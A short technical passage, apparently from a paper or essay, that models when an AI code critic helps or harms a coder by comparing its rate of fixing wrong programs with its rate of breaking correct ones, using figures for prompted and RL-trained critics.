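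The critic should get test results before it gets training, since Xie and colleagues' prompted critic matched their RL-trained one when it had them. Training becomes more attractive when tests are slow or incomplete. How good a critic needs to be depends on the coder, and a formula in *PACE* for rounds of discussion can also describe a round of criticism. Let p be the share of programs that are correct before the critic comments, a the chance that its advice fixes a wrong program, and b the chance that its advice breaks a correct one. The share of correct programs then changes by

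(1 − p) × a − p × b,

which is positive only if p is below a / (a + b).

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the prompted critic's advice fixed about 2.5% of the wrong programs and broke about 23% of the correct ones, so it would help only a coder that is right less than about 10% of the time. The RL-trained critic fixed 5.1% and broke 10.8%, which raises that limit to about 32%. With test results, the prompted critic broke none, so its advice could help any coder that still makes mistakes. These estimates assume that both rates stay the same for a better coder, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Even so, a critic that helps a weak coder may harm a strong one, so a developer who upgrades the coder should measure both rates again.
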